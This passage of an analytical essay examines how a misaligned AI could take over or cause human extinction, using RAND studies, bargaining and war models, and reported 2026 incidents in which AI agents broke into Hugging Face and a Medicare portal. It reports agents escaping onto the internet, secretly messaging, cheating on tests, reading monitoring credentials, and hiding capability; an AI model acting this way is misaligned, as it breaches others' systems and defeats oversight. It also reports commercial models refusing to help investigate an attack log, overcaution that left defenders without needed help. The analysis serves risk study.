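The Existential Risk Observatory objects that a superintelligence would have no reason to limit itself to the three methods RAND thought of. In its view, RAND's team was trying to predict what something vastly smarter than they were would do.

The strength of this objection depends on how likely the team was to find a method if one existed. Suppose someone thinks, before reading the study, that there is an even chance that a workable method exists. Let *q* be the probability that the team would find such a method if there was one. If the team finds nothing, the chance that one exists falls to

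(1 − *q*) / (2 − *q*)

This is about 9 percent for *q* = 0.9, so a failed search would be quite reassuring, but it is still 44 percent for *q* = 0.2. For methods that only a superintelligence could discover, *q* is zero by definition, so the study would not change the odds.

Some of RAND's results don't depend on how clever the attacker is, though. The nuclear result rests on the number of warheads, about 12,000, and on how much ash and fallout they could produce. Better planning alone can't increase that number. An AI could build more warheads, but it would need mines, factories and time, and people might notice. The finding on pathogens is less secure because it depends on how well an AI could reach isolated groups, and a better planner would presumably reach more of them.

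The team could not rule out pathogens, and they thought climate engineering might refute their hypothesis, so it is also misleading to say that they looked for a method and failed. The Observatory says the full study is more nuanced than Vermeer's commentary on it and finds plenty of reason for concern in the study. For example, the study treats two of the three routes to nuclear use as serious risks. The Observatory also disputes RAND's view that a pathogen attack would require capable robots to be common, arguing that an AI could hire or persuade people to do the work.

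A reader of the Observatory's reply complained that it contained no concrete counterexample. The reader argued that a rogue AI would have only a limited set of tools, so critics ought to be able to name a strategy that RAND had missed. The complaint is partly fair. The possibility of an unknown method is a good reason not to call extinction impossible, but it can't by itself support a probability above 90 percent, because nobody knows whether such a method exists. But anyone who did know a reliable way to kill everyone would have strong reasons not to post it publicly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* deliberately leaves out procedures for causing harm.

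### Winning without killing everyone

The Observatory's other main criticism is that conquerors rarely need to kill everybody. It gives the example of the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed 1,150 of the Netherlands' nine million people, or about one in 8,000, and the country surrendered. The same share of the world's present population would be about a million people. Once an AI had control, the Observatory says, it could kill the rest by whatever means it liked, for example by ordering one part of the population to kill another.

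The ratio is too low even for the Netherlands, because it leaves out the soldiers who died in the four days of fighting before the bombing. The Dutch could also expect most of their people to survive under the enemy they surrendered to, and their government carried on from London with powerful allies. People who believed surrender meant death would have much less reason to give up. An AI would therefore have an incentive to promise survival, whether or not it meant to keep the promise, and some governments would probably accept before others.

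The criticism makes RAND's answer less comforting, but doesn't refute it on the narrower question of whether an attack could kill everyone. An opening attack that left 99 percent of people alive could still end the contest if it persuaded the survivors that resistance was hopeless. Extinction would then depend on what the AI did with its power.

Ryan Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research estimate what might happen next. His figure of about 25 percent for extinction, given a takeover, comes from three causes:

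| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider effect |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion after the takeover | 15 percent | 25 percent chance that a high fraction of people die |
| An active wish to kill or drastically alter people | 4 percent | 8 percent chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5 percent, provided that expansion doesn't cause extinction | About a quarter of people die on average |

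The three chances of extinction add up to 24 percent, which he rounds to 25. In the remaining 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die. Those deaths add roughly another 25 percentage points to the average death toll, bringing it to about half of humanity.

On these figures, the fighting accounts for about a fifth of the risk of extinction. Most of the risk comes from industry that the AI builds after it has won. For example, the AI might take apart the biosphere for energy and materials and kill people as a by-product. RAND's conclusion that extinction would be implausible unless someone deliberately sought it applies only to the three methods in its study. An AI with complete control and no concern for people could cause extinction without making it a goal.

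Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that the AI would have at least a slight motivation to keep people alive. It might have picked up some concern for them in training, or other beings might reward it for sparing humans. These beings could be aliens it meets later, or ones it can never contact but whose choices it tries to predict (acausal trade). He also thinks there is about a 20 percent chance that a slight motivation would not be enough. Together, these estimates give a roughly 70 percent chance (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68) that the AI would have such a motivation and that it would be enough to protect people from the expansion.

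An AI that cared slightly about people might still not spare them. It might be so impatient that even a month's delay seemed too long. Several AIs might be competing in an industrial race, in which any that spared people would fall behind. Or the AI might never get round to sparing people, as human organisations often neglect tiny priorities. Even if sparing people took only a billionth of the resources that an AI could reach, that share might include whole galaxies, and the AI might prefer the galaxies.

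The commenter who gave no more than a 10 to 15 percent chance of even slight concern disputed Greenblatt's starting figure of 85 percent. He argued that getting an AI to care about people in the right way would require most of the work on alignment to succeed, and that if it had succeeded, there would probably have been no takeover. He put the chance of concern arising from training at only about 1 percent, and most of the rest of his estimate came from possible dealings with aliens. Replacing Greenblatt's 85 percent with 15 percent would make extinction far more likely than not. One reply to *But why would the AI kill us?* is nearer to Greenblatt's view, putting the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths closer to 50 percent than to 99.

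Estimates may differ partly because people define extinction differently. Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI scans their brains and stores copies without their consent. *AI 2027* therefore ends in extinction by his definition, even though the AI keeps copies it could later revive. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says no one can accurately guess the odds of an AI doomsday, and Greenblatt calls his own notes "pretty low-effort". His breakdown of the causes is probably more useful than the percentages.

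An AI's slight concern for people would protect them much less during the takeover itself, when sparing them might make the AI lose. Greenblatt expects a weaker AI to be more likely to kill a large fraction of humanity, because it would have more trouble securing power while so many people were alive to oppose it. An overwhelmingly superior AI might take control while killing almost no one. Failed attempts could also kill many people, and if there were many rogue AIs, it would be more likely that at least one of them would benefit from a pandemic. But an AI that still relies on human allies has a reason to keep them alive.

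## What an AI would still need from people, and whether a fight could end in a settlement

The computers that run today's AI would stop working if the people who maintain them died. *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, an AI Impacts post about transformative AI (TAI), concludes that an AI in anything like the present economy would destroy itself by killing everyone. As long as an AI needs people, it has a reason to keep some of them alive, and people have something to bargain with.

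### What keeps an AI running

Electricity is the most urgent need. Most data centres rely on people to run the power stations that supply the grid and to deliver fuel for backup generators. An AI could try to make its own power. *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI* (2025) proposes data centres that get all their electricity from local sources, and estimates that building and equipping a 500-megawatt one would cost $25–30 billion. Its author knew of no data centre that already ran this way.

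Even a data centre with its own power needs technicians. *Transforming Future Data Center Operations and Management via Physical AI* (2025) cites a finding by the Uptime Institute, an industry body, that only 19 percent of operators expected AI to replace their human staff soon. Replacing staff is difficult partly because operators keep their equipment within safe, standard settings, so an AI has little data on what happens outside them.

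New chips are less urgent, because a chip can work for years. An AI that could not replace its chips might survive for a while, but it could hardly grow, and it would eventually fail. Making chips involves many companies in many countries. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes the main bottlenecks. The Dutch company ASML has a unique position in making the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan dominates advanced manufacturing, and a few Korean and American firms supply the fast memory. None of them could operate alone, because American chip designers need Asian factories, which need foreign equipment and materials.

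An AI that owned the machines for making chips might still need the knowledge of the people who run them. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the equipment and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because the workers know things nobody has written down, such as which settings keep a particular machine working. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this knowledge. A very capable AI might also work it out by trial and error.

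An AI would also need the work done further up the supply chain. Lee mentions miners, loggers and the people who climb telephone poles to replace cables. If machines could do 99 percent of the work at a mine in Chile but the rest took a person, that person would have to be in Chile. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* agrees that chip factories are the main difficulty, but suggests that robots building more robots might solve it in around a year. The resulting economy would have to be about as large as the world's present one, though, and would be hard to hide.

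Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. Nobody seems to have counted, and she would like someone to do so across the whole supply chain. The number matters because an AI that needed only a few thousand workers might get by with a small group of willing or coerced helpers. Lee can imagine people without special training doing the work by wearing head cameras and following an AI's spoken instructions, but he thinks it would take tens of millions of them. Cotra thinks it more likely than not that robots could do all the work within ten years, while Lee's median guess is fifty.

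AIs would stop depending on people once they became self-sufficient. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, calls a population of AIs self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. The AIs would need to maintain the power supply, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build housing for the chips. They would also have to cope with rare disasters, such as geomagnetic storms.

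But they wouldn't need to do any of this well. An AI that had killed everyone could survive on slow, wasteful production, as long as it replaced its equipment faster than the equipment broke. Cotra calls the point when machines can first produce anything at all by themselves *adequacy*. A later essay in Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, points out that removing people from any major sector would still stop its output entirely, however good the machines are.

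### Why a patient AI would wait

AIs' dependence on human labor protects people much better against extinction than against takeover. Cotra argues that AIs would have to become self-sufficient before they killed the last human, but might control the world while people still did the physical work.

An AI's need for human workers might not protect most people. Suppose an AI needs 50 million workers, and each of them needs ten others to grow food, run hospitals and raise children. That makes 550 million people, or about 7 percent of humanity. The AI would have no practical reason to keep the other 93 percent alive.

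Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, find a similar pattern in a mathematical model of two populations. Their AIs spread by natural selection rather than by planning, and when a shared failure knocks out many copies at once, people restore some of them. If the AIs can't restore themselves, a shrinking human population makes fewer repairs, so the AIs also become rarer and do less harm. Under the model's assumptions, this stops them from driving the human population to zero. Once the AIs can recover by themselves, that protection disappears and people can die out. The model is an abstract one of growth rates, but it usefully adds to Cotra's argument because the result doesn't depend on anyone's intentions.

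An AI that does plan has a reason to wait for that point. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, provides a simple way to see what would affect its decision. The AI earns one unit of reward in each period and values each later period 1 percent less than the one before. While people control it, there is a 1 percent chance per period that they shut it down for good. The reward it can expect if it never rebels is

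1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 50

If the AI seizes control immediately, it loses a one-off amount *C* and is then safe for ever, for a total value of 99 − *C*. It therefore rebels if *C* is below about 49. Saklakov assumes that *C* and the danger of shutdown never change, and that a takeover always succeeds. Under those conditions the AI gains nothing by waiting, so it attacks either immediately or never.

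Dependence on people changes this, because as robots replace workers, the AI would lose less by attacking. Suppose it would lose 40 units by attacking today but only 5 in ten periods' time. Attacking today is worth 99 − 40 = 59. Waiting ten periods is worth about 86, even allowing for a 1 percent chance of being shut down in each period. If that chance is 10 percent, waiting is worth only about 36, and the AI does better to attack at once.

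The two figures are invented, but comparing them shows a real difficulty. An AI that feels safe can wait until it no longer needs people, and the contest would then probably be short, because people would have little left to withhold. An AI that expects to be shut down soon might attack while it still relies on people's power stations. That contest would start earlier and might last longer, but people would have a much better chance of winning. Strict oversight might therefore make a conflict more likely in the near future and still be a good idea.

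People can also come to depend on AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that if hospitals, banks and transport networks run on AI, switching it off would cause serious disruption. An organisation might still have the legal right and the physical means to switch it off but no workable alternative. Backup systems, staff who still know how to do the work and rehearsed handovers would reduce the problem. Without them, giving up AI would become harder over the same years that AI was learning to operate without people.

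### When a bargain leaves both sides better off

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) uses a bargaining model to work out how much an AI must depend on people for them to get a good deal. The model compares people's welfare under an agreement with their welfare before AI existed, so people who fall below that standard might be poorer but still alive. It doesn't predict who would win a war.

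People and a single AI divide the world's resources, and people receive a share *x*. Their welfare is

1 − e^(−*sx*)

where *s* measures how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had everything (*x* = 1) and *s* was 1. To be as well off as they were then, they need *sx* = 1, so the share they need is 1/*s*. If AI makes resources five times as productive, people need only one fifth of them.

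The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep without human help. It ranges from 0, where the AI can produce nothing alone, to 1, where people add nothing. To get people's help, the AI must leave them at least enough to sustain their labour and institutions. The assumption here is that this takes less than one fifth of all resources.

An AI that gives people a share *x* keeps 1 − *x* and uses it at full productivity. If it took everything and worked alone, its output would be only θ of the maximum. An AI that cares nothing about people therefore gains from the deal only if

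1 − *x* > θ, or *x* < 1 − θ

With θ at 0.5, giving people any share between 20 and 50 percent leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other. With θ at 0.75, only shares between 20 and 25 percent do. At 0.8 no share does, so exchange can fail even when the AI would still lose a fifth of its output without people.

People can also get a better deal by threatening to do damage. Mohseni uses γ for the output that the AI would lose in a conflict, as a fraction of what it could produce with all the resources and full human help. In this example, an agreement that the AI accepts and that leaves people at least slightly better off than before AI requires

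1 − θ + γ > 0.2

People must be able to destroy more than a tenth of the AI's potential output if θ is 0.9, and more than a fifth once θ reaches 1. Mohseni does not call the arrangement at θ = 1 mutually beneficial, because the AI would be better off if people did not exist.

Such a threat loses value as the AI's economy grows. If people could destroy 30 percent of its potential output today, the same weapons could destroy only 3 percent after that potential had grown tenfold. To keep the threat at 30 percent, people would need the ability to do ten times as much damage.

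People may not get a good deal even when one exists. An AI with enough bargaining power would offer them only what keeps them working, or what they could expect if talks broke down. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of assumptions. A deal good for both sides was possible in 62 percent of them, but an AI with no concern for people agreed to one in only 37 percent. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose for the assumptions, so they are not forecasts.

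People would not bargain as a single party, either. If several groups can supply the same labour, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have had without a deal. The people the AI can't replace have the leverage. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 percent of the population controls the computing supply chain and stays as well off as before AI until θ reaches about 0.92. Everybody else starts to need the AI to care about them much earlier. ASML's engineers would be far better placed than most miners, unless miners worldwide formed a union.

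Mohseni accepts the objection that an AI that doesn't need people might leave them alone, but only if it can get everything it wants without taking anything they have. An AI might want people's land and energy, and it could outbid them for both without fighting. Similarly, most of America's horses and mules disappeared without a war after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

The least certain part of Mohseni's argument is the assumption that AI will become independent as it becomes more capable. If the economy keeps producing new tasks that only people can do, θ might never reach the danger zone. Mohseni also predicts that independent AIs would need to be near-perfectly aligned, but this requires a further assumption that their appetite for resources grows without limit.

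### Why they might fight anyway

War destroys things that both sides want, so a settlement should usually be better for both than fighting. The political scientist James Fearon described this puzzle in 1995 and gave reasons why rational opponents still fight. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's approach to AI.

Suppose a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources, the winner would take the rest, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side's expected share is then 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 percent. Any peaceful split that gives each side more than 40 percent, such as 50-50 or 55-45, is better for both.

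No settlement can satisfy both sides if they are too optimistic about winning. If each believes it has a 70 percent chance of victory, each expects a war to bring it 56 percent of what is at stake, and no division can give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely with AI. Test scores don't translate into a chance of military victory, and there has been no earlier war like it to learn from. Some officials might think of AI as a mere tool and put their own chance of victory at 100 percent.

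Sharing what they know might not solve this, because both sides have an incentive to bluff. In another part of Mohseni's analysis, people would halt a very capable AI if they recognised it. Every such AI then hides its ability, including the ones that mean no harm, under certain conditions, most importantly that it gives up little by hiding and is likely to succeed.

A change in the balance of power can cause a war even if both sides agree about the odds. Suppose people have a 60 percent chance of winning now but will have only a 20 percent chance next year. If war destroys the same 20 percent of the resources, people can expect 48 percent from fighting now. If they wait, the AI will be able to expect 64 percent from a war, so it will leave them at most 36 percent, and they do better to attack now.

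Both sides would prefer a permanent fifty-fifty split to war, since the AI can expect only 32 percent from fighting today. But people have no reason to believe that the AI will honour the agreement once it is stronger. Goldstein compares this to Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, meant to stop Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons. The AI can follow the same reasoning and may decide to strike first.

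Some of the most obvious concessions would make the problem worse. An AI that accepted an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, as would people who let it improve itself. Goldstein sees no easy compromise, because even a limited right to self-improvement would shift the balance of power a little.

Goldstein also doubts that the two sides could keep a war limited. Human enemies sometimes stop at a river or spare each other's cities without a formal agreement, because both can recognise the line and have something similar to lose. The economist Thomas Schelling called such lines *focal points*. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and its enemy gets 0.3. Holding back is then worthwhile only for a side that thinks its enemy is more likely than not to do the same.

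An AI might have no civilians or cities of its own to protect. Its data centres might stand inside human cities, so attacking them would kill many people. Goldstein suggests creating artificial focal points, for example by giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica. Another suggestion, borrowed from the physicist Leo Szilard, is to publish a list that pairs each human city with a computing cluster, showing what each side would lose if it attacked the other.

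Goldstein's paper uses game theory to model conflict with AIs whose power is roughly comparable to humanity's. He says that such models don't apply to dramatically stronger systems, just as nobody needs game theory to explain why people step on anthills. They might still apply to a superintelligence, but only while it depended on human power stations, because that dependence could make it easy to hurt.

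### When the fighting would stop

The same causes help explain how long wars last. If two sides fight because they disagree about who is stronger, the fighting gives them evidence. In the example above, both sides began with a 70 percent estimate of their own chances. If one loses some battles and lowers its estimate to 50 percent, the two now expect 56 and 40 percent from continuing. That adds up to 96, so a settlement is possible again. Reaching one may still take a long time. Negotiators in the Korean War began talks in July 1951 and signed an armistice two years later.

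Battles do much less to help enemies reach a settlement when the obstacle is distrust. A side that expects its enemy to break any agreement has a reason to keep fighting until the enemy can no longer threaten it. The Allies demanded unconditional surrender in the Second World War partly because they did not want Germany to recover and fight again, as it had after 1918.

A war against a misaligned superintelligence looks more like this second kind. People would be reluctant to accept a ceasefire that let the AI build more factories, and the AI would be reluctant to leave people free to build a rival. Each side would want to disarm the other completely, and people could never be sure they had succeeded, because a copy of the AI might survive on a server somewhere.

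On this reasoning, the least likely contest is a moderate one that ends in a stable peace. If one side is far stronger, its first attack might show this and lead to a quick surrender. If both have leverage, the fighting could last a long time, perhaps with truces. For instance, an AI that needed workers to run power stations might agree to stop attacking cities in return for electricity. As it learned to run more of the stations itself, it would have less reason to keep the agreement.

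This is an extrapolation from wars between human governments, which all had populations to feed and leaders who could die, and most of which expected to live next to their enemy afterwards. None of that has to be true of an AI, so the theory is a better guide to the obstacles to peace than to how long a war would last.

### Trade and legal rights for AI

The legal scholar Peter Salib and Goldstein have proposed making peace more attractive by giving AIs the right to make contracts and own property. Goldstein warns that AIs held in something like slavery would have a powerful incentive to rebel. An AI that could earn and keep money would have something to lose, and both sides could gain from repeated trade. Some political scientists think trade makes war between countries less likely for the same reason.

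One objection is that people could not enforce the deal. Mohseni points out that a right to trade prevents conflict only while trade is worth more to the AI than taking everything. The gains from trade shrink as θ rises and reach zero when the AI is independent. A court that orders the AI to respect human property then needs someone to enforce the order. If the enforcer is another AI, people depend on how much that AI cares about them. A constraint built into the AI might work, but that is a form of alignment, which trade was supposed to work without.

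Property rights might also make people lose their leverage sooner. An AI that can legally buy land, robots and power stations can use them to stop depending on people. It would not have to hide these purchases, because a peaceful AI with a growing business would make the same ones.

Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AIs, which they say "may simply not need anything from humans", so their proposal is more promising for the years before superintelligence than for a contest with one. The economist Robin Hanson is more hopeful about law in the long run. He thinks people could live like pensioners on what they own if everyone, including the AIs, accepts the same legal system.

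If people want binding promises from an AI, they should ask for them early. In Mohseni's model, people can halt the move to independent AI after the first of two periods. If the AI can commit itself to later terms before that point, people halt only when no possible deal would leave both sides better off. If the AI can't commit, people may stop a transition that would have benefited everyone. Any commitment made after people lose the power to halt will reflect the AI's stronger position. Nobody has yet shown how to bind a system that might later outwit whoever enforces the agreement.

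### Surrender, and losing without a fight

A government that expects to lose might give up before the fighting starts. That would solve much of the AI's problem, because it could then use the country's workers to run power stations and chip factories, and to build the robots that would eventually replace them. Its promise to spare the workers would be believable at first, because killing them would hurt the AI too, but much less believable once the robots were finished.

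Surrender could therefore end the contest quickly and postpone the greatest danger of extinction. That might still be worth it, because survivors would have more time for something to go wrong for the AI, and it might turn out to care about them slightly. But they would probably have less power to resist later than when they surrendered. Lee hopes that people would not put up with a society in which an AI directs them through earpieces.

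People might also lose their leverage without an ultimatum. According to Mohseni's summary, Jan Kulveit and his coauthors argue that states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human labour and thought. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need employees and customers. If AI can take over those roles, the institutions may carry on with little reason to look after anyone. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, adds that even solving the technical side of alignment would not settle what to do about this.

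Oil-rich states provide a partial precedent. Mohseni cites Michael Ross's finding that governments that rely little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them. But such states still need some of their people, and other countries can pressure them. A fully automated state might be freer of both constraints than any government in history.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a story about what work might be like shortly before the end of this process. AIs run companies and give polite instructions to human employees, many of whom realise that robots could do their jobs if the law allowed it. The AIs need them only as "a kind of physically embodied rubber stamp". These workers have jobs and wages but almost no leverage, because their position depends on a legal rule rather than on their skills.

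Resisting such a process would require people to act together, and they might not. One reason comes from Lo and Zhao's model, in which AIs that help people can keep an advantage over other AIs if people restore the helpful ones first after a failure. But checking which AIs deserve help takes effort, while everyone shares the benefits, so people who don't check do better than those who do. As fewer people check, the AIs have less to gain from being helpful. Kulveit and his coauthors add that governments may use AI to influence what their citizens think, which could make it even harder for people to organise.

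Mohseni recommends measuring how much of the labour, chips and power behind AI still requires people, as well as testing what AI can do. A government that tested only capability could miss a gradual loss of human leverage. For example, it might find that a system was no better than last year's at planning an attack, but not notice that the system's owner had just automated the last power station that still needed workers.

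## Whether people could detect, agree on and carry out a response

People can use their leverage over an AI only if they act in time. Someone has to notice the attack and work out who is behind it. Then enough people with authority must agree on a response and carry it out. A failure at any step can ruin the whole defence. If each of the four steps had an 80 percent chance of success, the chance that all of them succeeded would be

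0.8^4 ≈ 0.41, or about 41 percent.

The 80 percent figure is made up, and the steps affect one another. An attack that killed thousands of people overnight would be easy to notice, and the shock would help governments to agree. A hidden attack would be harder to deal with at every step. The calculation also allows for only one attempt, but several countries or companies might be able to respond separately.

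### How long people took to notice in 2026

Several times in 2026, AI agents (AI systems that carry out many-step tasks by themselves) broke into other organisations' computers without being told to. For two of these incidents, the published dates are complete enough to show how long each stage of detection and response took.

The better-known victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that OpenAI was training first got onto the internet without permission on 26 May. An OpenAI team saw some of this activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't understand what the agents were doing. They repaired the affected system and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents were secretly exchanging messages again, and their attack on Hugging Face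 peaked from 11 to 13 July.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, correctly blamed AI agents, but the company didn't know whose they were. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An alarm went off at OpenAI on 19 July, and on 20 July the company identified its own agents as the attackers. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* describes the moment of discovery, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that it had already done so.

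OpenAI therefore found out a week after the attack peaked, and nearly eight weeks after the agents first got online. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) covers the missed signals, some of which OpenAI has admitted could have led to an earlier response. The size of the attack took even longer to establish. People first thought one or two agents were involved, but in late August a METR investigation put the number at roughly 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

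News of a smaller incident travelled much more slowly. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent that was researching public spending on medicine broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that it saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the later dates, which come from emails and text messages that the Australian government released:

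- 19 June in Australia (still 18 June in the United States): the agent breaks in.
- 12 August: by this date, OpenAI has recorded the incident, which it found while reviewing billions of past runs.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public.
- 11 September: staff find the email during a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
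- 14 September: after a weekend, they start to check whether the weakness is real.
- Nine days after the email: the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security officials hear about it.

The news reached the Prime Minister's office 92 days after the break-in. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to notice the incident and another 29 to report it, and the government took the last nine to pass the news on. OpenAI said it had been "validating and investigating the facts" before it reported the incident, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

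Delays like these matter most if the attacker is growing. If a rogue AI doubled its number of running copies every week, it would have about 2.4 times as many after nine days, the time from 11 July to OpenAI's discovery, and about 9,000 times as many after 92 days. Nobody has seen an AI spread like this, and a real one might run out of computers to run on, but the example shows why a delay that does little harm in a minor incident could decide the outcome of a larger one.

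OpenAI's agents were far weaker than a superintelligence and were mostly trying to cheat on a test. They wrote down much of their reasoning in plain words, which helped investigators reconstruct what had happened. A superintelligence trying to stay hidden would presumably leave less of its reasoning to read. It might also target the people watching it. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents got far enough into the company's systems to read credentials for its security monitoring tool.

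On the other hand, neither break-in did much visible damage, so few people had reason to look for them. If an AI cut off a city's water, people would notice well within eight weeks. The delays are therefore better evidence about the hidden preparation that MIRI expects than about an open attack. Companies can also learn from such incidents. Hugging Face, for example, has changed its alarms so that a serious warning reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week.

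Hugging Face had another problem that could be much worse in a real conflict. It wanted an AI to go through a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack, but the commercial models it tried first refused because their safety rules couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own computers and did in hours what would usually take days. Defenders without such a model ready would have lost that time.

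### Working out who did it

Hugging Face publicly disclosed an attack on 16 July but did not know who was responsible until 20 July. A government under attack might have to decide whether to go to war before it knew who was responsible.

In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) put this problem to four groups of 11 to 14 people, 50 in all, in a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency. Seventeen participants were current or former US government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only the fourth group consisted entirely of officials. Each group met for two hours and played the president's most senior national security advisers.

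In the first half of the exercise, a cyberattack of unknown origin hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and intelligence reports describe similar attacks around the world. In the second half, a week later, the participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible. The agents have spread worldwide and are taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

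Before the participants knew the answer, the response they favoured depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and try to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Form a broad international coalition | Desirable ally |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it from spreading | Necessary partner |

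The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking for its help in shutting down networks, so wrongly blaming China could be worse than blaming no one. An official who was 60 percent sure of China's guilt and acted on it would run a 40 percent risk of attacking a country whose help might be essential. An AI could exploit this by making its own attack look Chinese. The participants in the exercise learned the truth after one week because the organisers told them, but a real government might never get such a clear answer.

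The participants also looked for "no-regret" responses, which would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested better defending critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might control, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they doubted that the government could do this well. They didn't know which machines were most at risk or whether anyone could shut down only those. They would also have needed quick help from the companies that make and run the machines, some of which were foreign companies.

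Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the AI had spread as far as it had in the second half of the exercise. That pessimism is weak evidence about a real attack, because the organisers decided how far the AI had spread. Everyone also played an American official, so nobody could find out how Beijing would have reacted. The exercise is better evidence of which decisions well-informed people would find hard.

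### Agreeing while an AI tries to divide people

People who agree on the culprit can still disagree about what to do. Two of Smith and colleagues' groups discussed what ordinary citizens should do about the rogue AI, and neither reached a consensus. Some participants wanted to encourage civilians to destroy machines that the AI might use, while others worried that civilians would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

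People may not even agree that there is a conflict. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical company whose AI has escaped. Several alarmed employees tell the public, and some commentators announce that humanity is at war. In a real case, many people would probably doubt them, especially if the AI had so far only copied itself. Switching off useful systems would cause certain and immediate harm to prevent something that might never happen, and anyone who expected to lose money would have a reason to ask for more proof.

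An AI could encourage those doubts. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. These are striking results for systems well short of superintelligence. But giving to charity is a much smaller decision than calling off a military operation, and officials would have colleagues to consult and good reason to distrust what they read.

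An AI wouldn't have to convince everyone, though. It could tell one ministry that China was responsible and another that the whole affair was a software fault, and the argument between them might last for days. How much this helps the AI depends partly on the rules for making decisions. Suppose ten governments must all consent to a response, and the AI has a 10 percent chance of stalling each of them. The chance that it stalls at least one, and so blocks the response, is

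1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65, or 65 percent.

If any six governments could go ahead without the others, the AI would have to stall five of the ten, and its chance of success would fall to about 0.2 percent. These figures assume that each government decides independently. A single forged document that fooled several of them at once would make it much easier for the AI to succeed under either rule. A majority would also not be enough if the response needed something that only one reluctant country controls.

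An emergency channel between governments could help with some of this. In all four runs of the RAND exercise, participants said they would need China's cooperation against a rogue AI, and they wanted a back channel that both governments were familiar with before a crisis. In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese government gave the dialogue a different name.

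A channel between governments gives officials a known place to call, which can save hours. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, some messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and the two governments set up a direct line the following year. If American officials discovered that an AI was imitating a Chinese attack, they would need a way to ask Beijing about it before anyone retaliated.

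But no channel can prove that a message is true. China might suspect that an American warning about a rogue AI was an excuse to make it shut down its data centres, and the United States might suspect the same of a Chinese warning. The two governments would still have to agree on what evidence to exchange and which systems to switch off, and be sure that the AI wasn't forging their messages. Participants in one RAND group pointed out that an AI as widespread as the one in the scenario would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so they wanted a secure system that didn't depend on those networks.

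News also has to reach the people who use the channel. OpenAI had a working email address for Services Australia, but its warning took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. A direct line between two presidents would not have helped in that time, because neither would have known there was anything to discuss.

### Three ways to fight back worldwide

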